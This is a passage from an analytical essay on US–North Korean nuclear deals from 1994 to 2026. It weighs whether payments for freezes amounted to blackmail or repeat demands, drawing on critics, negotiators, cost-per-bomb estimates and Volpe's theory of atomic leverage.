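IAEA inspections began only in 1992. North Korea declared that it had separated a trivial amount of plutonium. The inspectors' measurements suggested that it had separated more, but the inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs. The IAEA asked to inspect two waste sites that could settle the question. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

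The notice came two years before the treaty's members were due to decide whether to extend it, and diplomats feared that a withdrawal would make an extension less likely. In May, North Korea tested a missile over the Sea of Japan and said that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. In June it suspended its withdrawal. In July, at talks in Geneva, it suggested that it might give up its own reactors if the United States supplied modern ones.

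According to the History News Network, the two governments next chose a single day in March 1994, "Super Tuesday", for several steps at once. Inspectors would visit Yongbyon, the two Koreas would arrange to exchange envoys, South Korea would suspend a military exercise, and Washington would schedule more talks. The plan collapsed over the order of the steps and the limits North Korea put on the inspectors. On 19 March a North Korean official threatened to engulf Seoul in flames.

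In May, North Korea took its most dangerous step, unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor against the IAEA's warnings. The rods held roughly 25 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four or five bombs once separated. Unloading them also destroyed evidence of the reactor's history that inspectors could have used to estimate how much plutonium North Korea had already taken out. Clinton turned to sanctions, and the United States gradually strengthened its forces in the region. His officials were on the verge of seriously considering an attack on Yongbyon, according to Wit, Poneman and Gallucci (2004) in *Lessons From The Agreed Framework*, an extract from their book *Going Critical*. Gallucci had led the American negotiating team, and Wit and Poneman had worked on the crisis at the State Department and the White House.

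Former President Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang. Clinton's advisers were discussing sanctions in the White House when Carter appeared on CNN to announce terms he had worked out with Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader. Clinton accepted them as a basis for talks.

North Korea's conduct fits the brinkmanship that Schwarz and Sonin modeled. It raised the risk of war step by step and then stopped. Wit and his co-authors suggest that it may have left the inspectors in place in June 1994 because it knew that expelling them could bring an American attack. North Korea was also under pressure because China had begun to hint that it might not block sanctions.

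It is harder to show that the brinkmanship increased what the United States offered. North Korea asked for modern reactors ten months before it unloaded the rods, and the United States said in the month of the request that it was prepared to support the idea. The timing of inspections changed more. According to Thomas Wilborn of the US Army War College in *Strategic Implications of the U.S.-DPRK Framework Agreement* (1995), Washington had wanted inspectors to visit the waste sites before North Korea received anything, while North Korea had insisted that they would never go there. The two sides agreed that inspections would take place about five years later. That was a real gain for North Korea, but both governments had compromised.

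### What each side promised, and when

The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium led by the United States, was to deliver the oil and build two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors. Light-water reactors, the type used in American power stations, run on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have to import. The table draws on the *Agreed Framework* (1994), the American talking points issued with it, and later explanations by officials and critics.

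| When | North Korea | The United States and KEDO |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freezes the small reactor, the plant that separates plutonium, and work on the two unfinished reactors, under IAEA monitoring | Have already given Clinton's written assurance on the reactors and oil |
| Within three months | Eases its barriers to trade | Deliver the first 50,000 tons of oil and ease some trade restrictions |
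| Until the first new reactor runs | Maintains the freeze | Supply oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year |
| On signing a supply contract | Readmits routine inspectors to sites outside the freeze | Prepare and build the reactors |
| Before key nuclear parts arrive | Satisfies the IAEA about its past plutonium production | Finish much of the buildings, turbines and generators |
| Before the first new reactor runs | Ships the spent fuel rods abroad | Complete the first reactor |
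| Before the second is complete | Dismantles everything it froze | Complete the second reactor, with 2003 as the target |

The oil was an ongoing payment, the kind that gives a recipient something to lose by breaking the deal, and it depended on a freeze that inspectors could confirm. The reactors were closer to a lump sum that KEDO would hand over in stages, two of which required a verified result first. Clinton's letter, the first easing of trade restrictions and the plan for liaison offices in each capital required no nuclear step beyond the freeze.

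The negotiators set the oil at the amount needed to replace 250 megawatts of electricity. Gilinsky pointed out that this assumed North Korea would have finished its two larger reactors on time, run them continuously and used them to generate power. In 1994 only the 5-megawatt reactor was running, and by the same formula, replacing its output would have taken about 10,000 tons of oil a year. Under Nozick's rule, a seller may charge only for what he gives up, but most of the oil compensated North Korea for electricity it had never generated.

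The reactor schedule put most of the payers' costs early and most of North Korea's benefits late. Gilinsky estimated that the nuclear equipment made up only about 15 percent of a plant's cost, so KEDO could have spent most of its money before North Korea had to satisfy the inspectors. Because a power station without a reactor produces no electricity, North Korea could not have walked away with something useful at that point, but the payers would have been reluctant to abandon their growing investment.

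### The critics

Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group that tracked nuclear exports, gave the fullest early version of the precedent argument in Foresight's *Sizing Up the North Korean Nuclear Deal* (1995). He wrote that North Korea, the only country to have joined the NPT and then openly broken its inspection rules, would keep any bombs it had already made and be paid not to make more. He argued that the deal showed other countries they could join the treaty, secretly make bombs and expect billions of dollars' worth of free energy, even if they abused their people, sponsored terrorism and sold missiles.

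Milhollin also saw a more immediate effect. Washington had spent years persuading other governments not to build reactors for Iran, and now Russia planned to complete two at Bushehr. Russian officials told the Americans that they had every right to sell Iran what the United States and its allies were giving North Korea for nothing. The deal weakened Washington's argument with another supplier, even though no new state had built a threat. Russia wanted the sale anyway, so the deal may have been more an excuse than a motive.

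He thought North Korea had asked for nuclear reactors because they were slow to build. Gas, oil or coal plants would have taken one or two years, and North Korea would then have had to open its waste sites and begin dismantling its nuclear facilities just as quickly. With reactors, it could accept oil and trade until its economy recovered, then expel the inspectors and extract enough plutonium for five bombs from the stored rods. He expected the next administration to have to deal with the breach. Paul Wolfowitz, a former Pentagon official, had suggested a different exchange, in which North Korean forces would stand down in steps as each oil shipment arrived.

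Gilinsky and Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, warned of repeat demands in The Washington Post in March 1997, under a headline about how long Americans would live with blackmail. They objected that the rods would stay in North Korea until the first reactor was nearly ready, and that North Korea need not dismantle anything until the second was. Until then, it could threaten to restart its plants. They proposed that North Korea start dismantling the plants at once and continue in step with construction of the reactors. If it refused, they saw little reason to expect it to agree later, when the United States would have less left to withhold. The Nautilus Institute's *Assessing the Agreed Framework* (1997) summarizes their article and the reply to it.

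In his Hoover essay, Gilinsky compared the deal to paying a blackmailer for a photograph without getting the negative. He cited an episode in 1996, when a North Korean submarine landed armed men in South Korea and South Korea froze its work on the reactors. North Korea threatened to restart its nuclear program unless the project went ahead, and the State Department considered extra aid to obtain a gesture of regret. North Korea eventually gave a grudging one. North Korea was demanding a reward that Washington had already promised, but the extra aid would have been new and came closer to the pattern that critics feared.

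### The defenders

Howard Diamond of the Arms Control Association replied in the Post that the United States had met its main objective before it spent any money on oil. North Korea had stopped making and separating plutonium, and workers were sealing the rods in canisters. Diamond wrote that North Korea could collect at most heating oil and "some large concrete buildings" until the IAEA was satisfied, and that the agreement already matched construction to dismantling. Gilinsky answered that the timeline Diamond relied on showed no dismantling until the first new reactor was running, and the published terms support this. He also doubted that North Korea would ever produce evidence that it had broken the treaty, and he expected officials to settle for an inconclusive inspection to keep construction moving.

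Gallucci denied that the deal was blackmail. According to Wilborn, one of his arguments was that North Korea had accepted limits beyond those of the NPT, which lets members run such reactors and separate plutonium under inspection. This is a good answer if the deal is judged against North Korea's treaty obligations, but those obligations included inspections, which the deal postponed. North Korea had also promised South Korea in 1991 that it would not separate plutonium or enrich uranium. On precedent, Gallucci argued that no other case combined an isolated regime, a country divided by the Cold War, a hostile border with an American ally and this type of reactor, but a state hoping to copy North Korea might not think it needed all four.

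Leon Sigal, a former editorial writer at The New York Times, defended engagement in his book *Disarming Strangers* (1998). He argued that North Korea was playing tit for tat, cooperating when Washington kept its promises and retaliating when it did not. On that reading, a threat to restart a reactor was retaliation for a broken promise rather than a new demand for money.

Wit, Poneman and Gallucci defined blackmail more narrowly than the critics did. They wrote that a government submits to blackmail if it pays another not to do harm and then pays again for commitments already made. They favored deals that leave the United States better off every day the other side complies, and not much worse off if it cheats. They gave the Versailles Treaty as an example of the wrong kind of deal, because Germany rearmed in breach of it and changed the military balance before other countries responded.

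Their case also depends on the alternatives. Wilborn wrote that the administration doubted China would vote for sanctions or Japan would actively support them, and that it feared a second Korean war with very heavy casualties. When reporters asked the US Air Force chief of staff whether American forces could stop a North Korean attack before it reached Seoul, he said he could not answer. Containment would have avoided that risk, but North Korea could have kept separating plutonium. In *Seven Lessons for Dealing With Today's North Korea Nuclear Crisis*, another extract from the book, the three negotiators add that the deal kept North Korea in the NPT in May 1995, when the treaty's members agreed by consensus to extend it indefinitely.

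### Plutonium not made, and money spent

North Korea froze its nuclear plants on 2 November 1994, almost three weeks before the deadline, and kept them frozen until December 2002. How much plutonium the freeze prevented depends on whether North Korea would have finished its two larger reactors.

Gilinsky estimates that the small reactor could make a little over 5 kilograms of plutonium a year, and a 2010 Nautilus Institute paper gives about 6. Gallucci estimated 200 kilograms a year for the larger two, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). The highest figures come from Albright and Higgins (2000), in *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea*. They assumed that all three reactors would have been running by about 2000 and together making 210 to 280 kilograms a year, for a total of 1,700 to 2,400 kilograms by 2007. Subtracting the last four years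 at those rates leaves roughly 860 to 1,280 kilograms by the end of 2002.

*Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, a Congressional Research Service report (Manyin 2005), lists contributions to KEDO up to 2004 of $1,364 million from South Korea, $481 million from Japan, $405 million from the United States and $121 million from the European Union. About $1.75 billion of that came before 2003. The table divides this sum by the number of bombs that North Korea could have made, assuming 5 kilograms per bomb, as Albright and Higgins did.

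| Assumption about 1994 to 2002 | Plutonium not made | Bombs' worth | KEDO money per bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the small reactor runs | 40–48 kg | 8–10 | $175–220 million |
| The 50-megawatt reactor also runs from 1997, making 50 kg a year | 340–350 kg | about 70 | about $25 million |
| All three run by about 2000 | 860–1,280 kg | 170–255 | $7–10 million |

The highest estimate probably overstates how many bombs North Korea could have made. Albright and Higgins put the separation plant's capacity at 60 to 70 kilograms of plutonium a year, or double that with a second line that was nearly finished, so some of the plutonium might have remained in spent fuel. Gilinsky doubted that the larger reactors were as close to completion as officials said. A famine in the mid-1990s, which killed at least 600,000 people, would also have made the reactors harder to finish. After 2002 North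 Korea restarted the small reactor but never completed the others. They may never have been close to working, or eight years without construction may have ruined them, in which case the freeze had part of the effect of dismantling them.

The 8,000 rods are not in the table because the deal only delayed their use. In April 2003 North Korea said it had almost finished extracting plutonium from the rods, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

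Most of the money went into a construction site, where South Korean firms did much of the work, and never reached the North Korean government in a form it could use. North Korea consumed only the fuel oil, which cost about half a billion dollars, or some $60 million a year for eight years. Critics who say that Washington gave North Korea over $1 billion are also counting food aid supplied outside the agreement.

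Manyin and Nikitin (2014), in a later edition of *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, show that the American contribution rose from $9.5 million in 1995 to $90.5 million in 2002. The administration had told Congress that the contribution would not exceed $30 million a year. The promised tonnage of oil never changed, and the United States failed to get other governments to take over the bill, so the increase only resembles the rising price that Rosett predicted.

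The two promised reactors might have made matters worse. Milhollin calculated that they could produce about 400 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year if North Korea ran them for that purpose, compared with 150 from its own three reactors. Albright and Higgins replied that inspectors would easily notice a power station being run that way, and that North Korea's separation plant could not handle the fuel without extensive changes. North Korea's own reactors would also have been producing plutonium for years before the first new one started.

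### Late reactors and a secret program

KEDO and North Korea signed the supply contract in December 1995, eight months late, partly because North Korea objected to reactors from South Korea. The submarine landing delayed the project by several more months. By 1997 Gilinsky did not expect the first reactor before 2005, and by 2000 the expected date was 2007. Funding was also uncertain. The arms control analysts Cirincione and Wolfsthal warned in *Breach of Contract in Korea* (1998) that the House had refused to fund that year's oil, while the Senate wanted to tie it to North Korea's missile exports, which the deal did not cover.

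Martin (1999), in *Lessons of the Agreed Framework for Using Engagement as a Nonproliferation Tool*, blamed much of the nuclear deal's decline on the tying of other issues to it. The administration had deliberately kept the deal separate, but North Korea's missile test in August 1998, its incursions into the South and a suspected underground reactor made that separation hard to defend in Congress. 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015) suggests that the arrangement assumed a transformation in relations that was perhaps too ambitious.

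Sanctions relief was also slow. In January 1995 the United States allowed telephone links, credit card use, news bureaus and imports of magnesite, a mineral that North Korea exports. Clinton announced a general easing only in September 1999. Even then, American imports from North Korea were just $154,000 in 2000. Manyin thought the country had little to sell, since it also exported very little to Japan and Europe, where it faced few barriers.

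In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly confronted North Korean officials about a secret uranium enrichment program, and they reportedly admitted it. The program broke the 1991 promise to South Korea that the Agreed Framework had committed North Korea to carry out. In November KEDO's board stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted Yongbyon, and it soon left the NPT. KEDO suspended construction a year later and formally ended the project in 2005.

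Verification worked at the five facilities named in the deal, and in 1998 the IAEA expressed confidence that all of them had stopped operating. The agency had no comparable access to sites that North Korea had not declared, and the payments were not conditional on a search for them.

The oil cutoff also shows the limits of using one payment to enforce several promises. The oil was the reward for freezing plutonium production, and North Korea was still honoring that freeze when KEDO stopped the shipments to punish it for uranium enrichment. The United States then faced both programs. Continuing to pay would have preserved the plutonium freeze, but it would also have taught North Korea that it could break one promise and still be paid for keeping another.

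### Was this a repeat demand?

Milhollin foresaw much of how the deal ended, including the expulsion of inspectors and the extraction of plutonium from the rods. But that does not prove that North Korea broke the deal in order to sell it again. By 2002 it had received the oil, but it had no working reactor and little trade, and the two governments had never opened their liaison offices. North Korea had also broken its promise on enrichment. Since neither side had kept all its commitments, North Korea could have restarted its plutonium program to raise the price, to respond to the loss of oil, or to build bombs.

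Sigal's tit-for-tat account fits the threats of 1996 and the reactor restart after the oil shipments stopped. But neither tit-for-tat nor extortion explains the secret uranium enrichment, because an action puts no pressure on the other side if they don't know about it. North Korea may have wanted insurance in case the deal failed.

There is some evidence that the United States paid twice under the negotiators' own definition. North Korea had already agreed in 1991 not to separate plutonium, while Washington was withdrawing its nuclear weapons from South Korea and canceling a joint military exercise. In 1994 it received oil and the promise of reactors for a freeze that included the same commitment. But the American withdrawal was part of a worldwide one, so it is hard to call it a payment to North Korea. North Korea sold the freeze again in 2007, after testing a bomb, and that deal is a better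 case for judging whether the United States paid twice.

The case provides little evidence about whether rewards cause nuclear programs. All three reactors predate the American offer, which counts against the idea that North Korea built them to get a deal from Washington. Gilinsky, who disliked the deal, admitted in 1997 that nobody knew whether North Korea really wanted a bomb or was exploiting American fears to gain economic and political leverage.

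The record also doesn't show what would have happened without the deal. Defenders who credit it with preventing plutonium production assume that North Korea would have kept its program going through the famine. Rosett argues that the deal helped save a failing government, which assumes that other countries would have let it fail. China's behavior bears on both assumptions. Manyin reports that China cut food shipments to North Korea at the height of the crisis, perhaps by 80 to 90 percent, and restored them in 1996 and 1997, when famine threatened to bring down the government and drove refugees across the border. This suggests that outside pressure could have been severe for a while, but that China would probably not have allowed a collapse, whether or not the Americans paid.

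## North Korea's later deals, 1998 to 2026

While the 1994 freeze was still in force, the United States and North Korea began bargaining over a suspicious tunnel and then over missiles. After the freeze broke down, they bargained again over the reactor it had covered. Most of these rounds involved the same buyer and seller, and often the same buildings, so they provide better evidence on repeat demands than the 1994 deal does.

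### Access to a tunnel

In August 1998 The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had found a large underground site at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from Yongbyon, and suspected it would hold a secret reactor. The 1994 agreement did not cover undeclared sites, so Washington had to negotiate a visit, for which North Korea asked $300 million.

American officials refused to pay for a visit. In March 1999 the two governments agreed on repeated visits, and the United States offered a project to improve North Korea's potato harvest. It also pledged about 600,000 tons of food around that time. Officials called the food humanitarian and denied any link to the tunnel, but few outsiders believed them. An American team went in that May and found a large, unfinished and empty complex. A second team saw no change a year later.

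As far as anyone knows, North Korea had not built a threat at Kumchang-ri. American suspicion alone allowed it to sell access to the site, and Washington ended up roughly where it would have been if nobody had dug the tunnel. By Nozick's test the exchange was unproductive, and on its face it is the clearest case of the moral hazard that critics describe. But it is unclear how much extra food North Korea gained from the deal, since the United States had sent about 200,000 tons the year before, during the famine, and would probably have sent more in 1999 anyway. North Korea is also not known to have dug further tunnels in order to charge for inspections.

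### A pause in missile tests

On 31 August 1998, two weeks after the tunnel story, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. It was already exporting missiles, and in June its state media had said it would stop if the United States compensated it for the lost income. In later talks its negotiators asked for $1 billion a year. Washington refused to pay cash and offered better economic relations instead.

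In September 1999 the two sides reached a smaller deal. North Korea agreed not to test long-range missiles while talks continued, and Clinton announced an easing of sanctions that produced very little trade. The promise needed no inspectors, because satellites and radar can detect a launch. North Korea kept it for almost seven years. In 2005 it announced that it no longer felt bound because the talks had lapsed under President George W. Bush, and in July 2006 it fired seven missiles.

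North Korea kept exporting missiles, which Washington had not paid it to stop. In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a vessel carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, and the United States let the vessel continue because it had no legal grounds to seize the cargo. It is hard to say whether North Korea's demand for $1 billion a year to end the exports was extortion. A state that gives up a real export business loses income, and under Nozick's rule it may charge for that. But no outsider could check what the business earned, and North Korea had an incentive to exaggerate.

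### Oil for each disabling step

After the Agreed Framework collapsed, China hosted talks from 2003 with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 the six governments issued a joint statement in which North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programs. The others offered energy aid and agreed to discuss providing a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". The next day North Korea said it would give up nothing until it had the reactor.

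That month the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern, and the authorities there froze about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea stayed away from the talks, launched missiles and, on 9 October 2006, tested a nuclear device.

Four months later, in February 2007, North Korea agreed to a deal that promised it 50,000 tons of fuel oil for shutting and sealing the Yongbyon plants. It would get up to 950,000 tons more, or other aid of the same value, for declaring all its nuclear programs and disabling the plants. Disabling meant removing enough equipment that a restart would take about a year. North Korea refused to shut anything down until it got its $25 million back, and it missed the first deadline while American officials looked for a bank willing to move the money.

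Most of the terms had been on the table since 2005, before North Korea tested a bomb, though the sequence makes them look like a reward for the test. After the test, Washington became willing to meet North Korean negotiators alone and to undo the bank freeze. The test may therefore have done more to speed up a deal and free the $25 million than to secure the oil.

North Korea shut the reactor in July 2007, and IAEA inspectors confirmed it. American technicians then supervised the disabling work on site. The payers sent oil in installments while North Korea worked through 11 steps, eight of which it had finished by mid-2008. When oil arrived late, North Korea slowed the unloading of fuel rods from about 80 a day to 15. One advantage of small installments is that each side could answer a small default with a small one. In June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of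 television cameras.

The scheme worked less well for rewards that could not be divided. Washington had promised to take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, then held back until North Korea accepted a plan to verify its declaration. In August 2008 North Korea stopped the disabling work, and in September it removed the inspectors' seals from its plutonium separation plant. The United States took North Korea off the list on 11 October, and the disabling work resumed. Critics can reasonably call this extortion because North Korea had not accepted a verification plan, while defenders can reasonably say it was holding Washington to its promise.

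Nobody verified the declaration. Ford (2011), in *Challenges of North Korean Nuclear Negotiation*, records that North Korea denied receiving nuclear help from Pakistan and said that the thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes it had bought, of a grade suited to centrifuges, were for rockets. It would only "acknowledge" U.S. concerns about uranium, and only in a confidential side letter. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall with some 2,000 centrifuges.

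The six-party deal collapsed after talks broke down in December 2008 over whether inspectors could take samples. The other countries had already delivered about three-quarters of the promised aid. In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, and it expelled the inspectors when the Security Council condemned the launch. It tested its second nuclear bomb in May.

### The Leap Day deal

On 29 February 2012, two months after Kim Jong Un succeeded his father, the United States and North Korea announced another deal. North Korea would stop long-range launches, nuclear tests and nuclear activity at Yongbyon, including uranium enrichment, and would let inspectors back in to confirm it. The United States would send 240,000 tons of food. American officials chose foods for small children, such as enriched biscuits and corn-soy blend, because an army has less use for them than for rice.

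In March 2012 North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite, arguing that a space rocket was not a missile. American negotiators said they had told North Korea beforehand that any such launch would break the deal, though the written statements did not spell this out. The rocket failed on 13 April, and Washington withheld the food. North Korea tested a third bomb in February 2013.

This deal came closest to what critics want. The payer withheld the reward until it saw compliance, so it lost nothing when North Korea didn't comply, but it also gained nothing. Withholding a reward protects the payer's budget, but if North Korea values a rocket launch more than 240,000 tons of food, the danger grows as fast as before.

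### Singapore and Hanoi

The next round came after North Korea had greatly increased the danger. Litwak (2017), in *Preventing North Korea's Nuclear Breakout*, counts two nuclear tests and some two dozen missile launches in 2016, then 23 ballistic missile launches in 2017 and a powerful nuclear explosion that North Korea called a hydrogen bomb. The Security Council responded with much heavier sanctions. President Donald Trump threatened "fire and fury", then met Kim in Singapore in June 2018, where they signed a short statement committing North Korea to work toward denuclearization.

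In his 2018 update, Litwak gives two explanations for Kim's turn to diplomacy, which he treats as compatible. Sanctions had shrunk the economy, and Kim had finished an ambitious round of tests and was in a position to stop. After the summit, North Korea reportedly rejected an American proposal that it give up 60 to 70 percent of its stockpile at once. It also balked at listing its nuclear sites. Litwak thinks it saw such a list as a set of targets for American bombers if talks failed. Its refusal seriously hinders paying for verified results, because inspectors need the list before they can verify anything.

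At Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea offered to dismantle the Yongbyon plants with American experts present. In return, it asked for relief from five UN sanctions resolutions passed in 2016 and 2017, which covered most of its exports. Trump wanted it to give up more, including an enrichment site outside Yongbyon, and the summit ended early without an agreement. North Korea resumed short-range missile tests within three months and intercontinental ones in 2022.

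The sanctions under negotiation at Hanoi were penalties for North Korea's tests over the previous three years. Lifting them would have returned the country to roughly its trading position of early 2016, but it would not have recovered three years of lost exports, so the relief was not pure gain. North Korea would, however, have kept the bombs and missiles it had developed in the meantime, along with its other enrichment plant, which could have made up some of the production it gave up.

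### "The same horse"

In May 2009, days after North Korea's second nuclear test, US defense secretary Robert Gates said at a conference in Singapore, "I'm tired of buying the same horse twice." He objected to paying North Korea to return to where things had stood before its latest provocation. Whether he was right depends on what each deal achieved.

| Deal | What North Korea offered | Had it sold or promised this before? | What it received | What followed |
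|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | A freeze on plutonium at Yongbyon | It promised South Korea in 1991 not to separate plutonium | Oil; two reactors, never finished | Freeze ended in 2002 |
| 1999 | Visits to Kumchang-ri | No | Food and a potato project | Teams found an empty tunnel |
| 1999 | No long-range missile tests during talks | No | Eased sanctions | Tests resumed in 2006 |
| 2007 | Shutting and disabling Yongbyon | The shutdown, yes; the disabling, no | About 750,000 tons of oil or equivalent; $25 million unfrozen; removal from the terrorism list | Inspectors expelled in 2009 |
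| 2012 | No tests, launches or enrichment at Yongbyon | The launches, yes; the enrichment pause, no | Nothing | Rocket launch six weeks later |
| 2019 | Dismantling Yongbyon | Promised in 1994 and 2005 | Nothing | No agreement |

Gates was right that in 2007 North Korea sold the closure of the same reactor and separation plant that it had closed in 1994. It is less clear that Washington was cheated. The oil in the 1994 deal paid for the freeze year by year, like rent, so once the oil stopped in 2002, Washington should have expected to pay again in 2007. His complaint applies better to what the payers spent on outright purchases under the first deal, above all the reactors that nobody finished.

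North Korea received the equivalent of about 430,000 tons of oil a year for keeping Yongbyon shut under inspection for about 21 months. The 1994 deal had promised 500,000 tons a year and two power stations. The payment had not risen, which counts against the claim that each settlement becomes the minimum for the next.

The second freeze cost about as much per year as the first but covered less, so on this count Gates understated the problem. By 2007 the two unfinished reactors that the first freeze had covered were derelict, so the same amount of oil stopped the production of perhaps 10 kilograms of plutonium, or two bombs' worth, over the 21 months. North Korea also kept the plutonium it had separated since 2003, which the 1994 freeze had held in sealed storage.

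North Korea disabled its reactor and demolished the cooling tower under the 2007 deal, and the reactor did not run again until 2013, four years after the payments stopped. At the usual estimate of 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, it could have made about 24 kilograms in that time. North Korea may have had its own reasons for leaving the reactor idle while it built centrifuges. If the disabling kept it idle, the deal prevented more plutonium production after it collapsed than while the oil was arriving.

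### Enough to threaten, little enough to give up

North Korea received the most in the years before it tested a nuclear weapon. By 2019 it had dozens of bombs, but it left the Hanoi summit with nothing. The political scientist Tristan Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017) offers a general explanation for why a greater danger may not bring a larger payment. A state seeking payment for restraint must convince the buyer that it will build a bomb if refused and that it will not build one if paid. Moving closer to the bomb makes the threat more believable, but it makes the promise harder to make and to believe. Volpe finds that the best bargaining position lies between these extremes. In his studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea, it is consistently the point where a state can make fissile material.

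Suppose, for illustration, that a neighbor's bomb would mean a loss of 50 for the buyer. The buyer will pay at most 50 multiplied by the chance that the payment prevents the bomb. The seller will accept no less than the program is worth to it.

| Stage | Most the buyer would pay | Least the seller would take | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work, 5 percent chance of a bomb | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
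| Making fissile material, 60 percent chance | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Bombs in hand, sale of the whole arsenal | 50 | 70 | None |
| Bombs in hand, sale of further production only | 15 | 8 | 7 |

In the first row, a deal is possible but small. In the second, both sides can gain a lot. In the third, the arsenal deters invasion and the leader's standing at home may depend on it, so the seller wants more than the buyer will give. The last row is the case for a freeze, which depends on the buyer's confidence that the seller will honor it. If the buyer sees only an even chance of that, the freeze's value to the buyer falls from 15 to 7.5 and no deal is possible.

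*The Unraveling of North Korea's Proliferation Blackmail Strategy* (Volpe 2017) applies this argument to the record. In the early 1990s the plutonium plants at Yongbyon were just starting up, so North Korea could threaten to produce bomb material and could also offer to stop without giving up much. It lost that position by producing plutonium in quantity and testing a weapon. Volpe argues that the government then had too much to lose by reversing course or even freezing its work, but that its negotiators later behaved as if it could still stop as easily as before. Schwarz and Sonin also conclude that a finished bomb is a poor tool of blackmail, but in their model the reason is that the bomb is too blunt a threat.

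The 2007 deal does not fit Volpe's account neatly. North Korea had tested a bomb four months earlier, yet it still sold a shutdown of Yongbyon and let American technicians remove equipment. The account could still hold if North Korea valued Yongbyon less by then because it had some bombs and a second route to making them, through uranium. In that case, it sold the part of the program it could most easily give up and was never really willing to sell the arsenal itself.

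The theory is not the only possible explanation for the years after 2009, because American policy changed too. American officials had concluded that North Korea would not keep a deal, and the Obama administration adopted a policy of "strategic patience", which Litwak says amounted in practice to acquiescence while the arsenal grew. The lack of a lasting deal could therefore reflect American unwillingness to buy, a North Korean price that was too high, or both. The Leap Day deal suggests both, since Washington offered only food and North Korea gave that up to launch one rocket.

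### Did North Korea ever mean to sell?

By contrast, Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, argued in 2011 that American policymakers increasingly thought North Korea was not serious about disarming and would not keep its word if it signed a deal. Much of his paper lists denials that turned out to be false. In 1989 North Korean officials called the idea of a weapons program "an utterly groundless lie". In 1991 Kim Il Sung told an American congressman that North Korea had no plant for separating plutonium, but IAEA inspectors later walked through one. In 1994 Kim promised never to have nuclear weapons.

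Ford says North Korea's nuclear ambition began long before the deals. In East German records from 1981, North Korean officials tell a Communist Party delegation that they need the atom bomb. He also says serious work on uranium began before the Agreed Framework. In his account, Benazir Bhutto, then prime minister of Pakistan, brought computer disks of centrifuge data to Pyongyang in 1993, and a senior defector said the two countries agreed in 1996 to trade enrichment help for long-range missile technology.

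Some of this evidence is weak, including defectors' stories and a KGB report that North Korea had completed a bomb by 1990. That report is hard to reconcile with North Korea's first test, which came 16 years later and produced a very small explosion. The false denials are not conclusive either, because a state that hopes to sell a program also has reason to hide parts of it. The uranium work is the strongest evidence, because North Korea hid the centrifuges from possible buyers until 2010.

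Volpe accepts much of this. He writes that the ruling family had long wanted nuclear weapons to make up for its weaker conventional forces, but bargained for two reasons. First, the 1994 deal reduced the risk of an American strike on Yongbyon while the program was fragile, and it left room to develop missiles and enrichment at other sites. Second, the regime needed foreign money to keep its elite loyal after Soviet aid ended. Litwak similarly describes the weapons as both a deterrent and the one asset the family can "monetize".

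On these accounts, North Korea used the deals both to gain time and to get paid for restraint. If so, the payments did not create the threat, but they may have protected the program or, as Rosett argued, helped the government survive. But the plutonium plants were idle from 1994 to 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb only after they had run again for three years. If the deals were a cover for the program, North Korea still gave up about eight years of plutonium production.

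Ford, drawing on scholars of North Korean diplomacy, suggests a third possibility. Americans treat a signed agreement as the end of a negotiation, while North Korean officials are said to treat it as one stage in a relationship, open to revision at any time. This would explain many of the extra demands even if North Korea had no plan to extort. The motive hardly matters to the payer, since an agreement that one side always reopens costs more than its stated price.

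### Bargaining in 2026

North Korea now says it will not trade away its nuclear weapons. In June 2026 it called the matter "irreversibly finalized", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea calls denuclearization an 'irreversibly finalized' matter* (2026). The arsenal has grown, and in August Trump put it at 57 weapons. In September South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said his government's assessment was that the North could make 10 to 20 more each year and might already be doing so. The IAEA found that builders had finished the outside of another extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). The agency has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and monitors the program through satellite images and published material.

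In an interview with The New York Times, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *South Korea urges Donald Trump to ease North Korea sanctions*, Lee proposed easing sanctions, "which are not particularly effective anyway", if North Korea stopped developing more nuclear weapons and intercontinental missile technology. Reductions would come later, as each side responded to the other's concessions. He said that seeking denuclearization now would accomplish nothing, and that once North Korea had enough weapons to feel safe, it would be tempted to export them. Moon Chung-in, a South Korean foreign policy scholar, described a similar order to Bahk (2026) in *Denuclearization can no longer be on agenda for US-NK talks*, with suspension first, then reduction, then elimination.

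Washington has sent mixed signals. In August the State Department's summary of a call between the two countries' foreign ministers left out denuclearization. Park (2026) reported the omission as a possible opening to Pyongyang in *North Korea denuclearization missing from US readout*. Days later the department restated its commitment to "complete" denuclearization. In November The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had tried to arrange a summit during Trump's trip to Asia. According to Kim Hyo-jin's (2026) Korean-language summary of the report, *트럼프, 김정은에 만나자 요청했지만⋯北 조건 내걸어 무산*, they considered declaring the Korean War over and issuing a statement that would neither recognize North Korea as a nuclear power nor demand that it disarm. In exchange they would have asked for limits on nuclear and missile tests. North Korea set conditions that Washington would not accept, and the summit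 did not happen. An administration official denied any such push, and the White House said its policy was unchanged.

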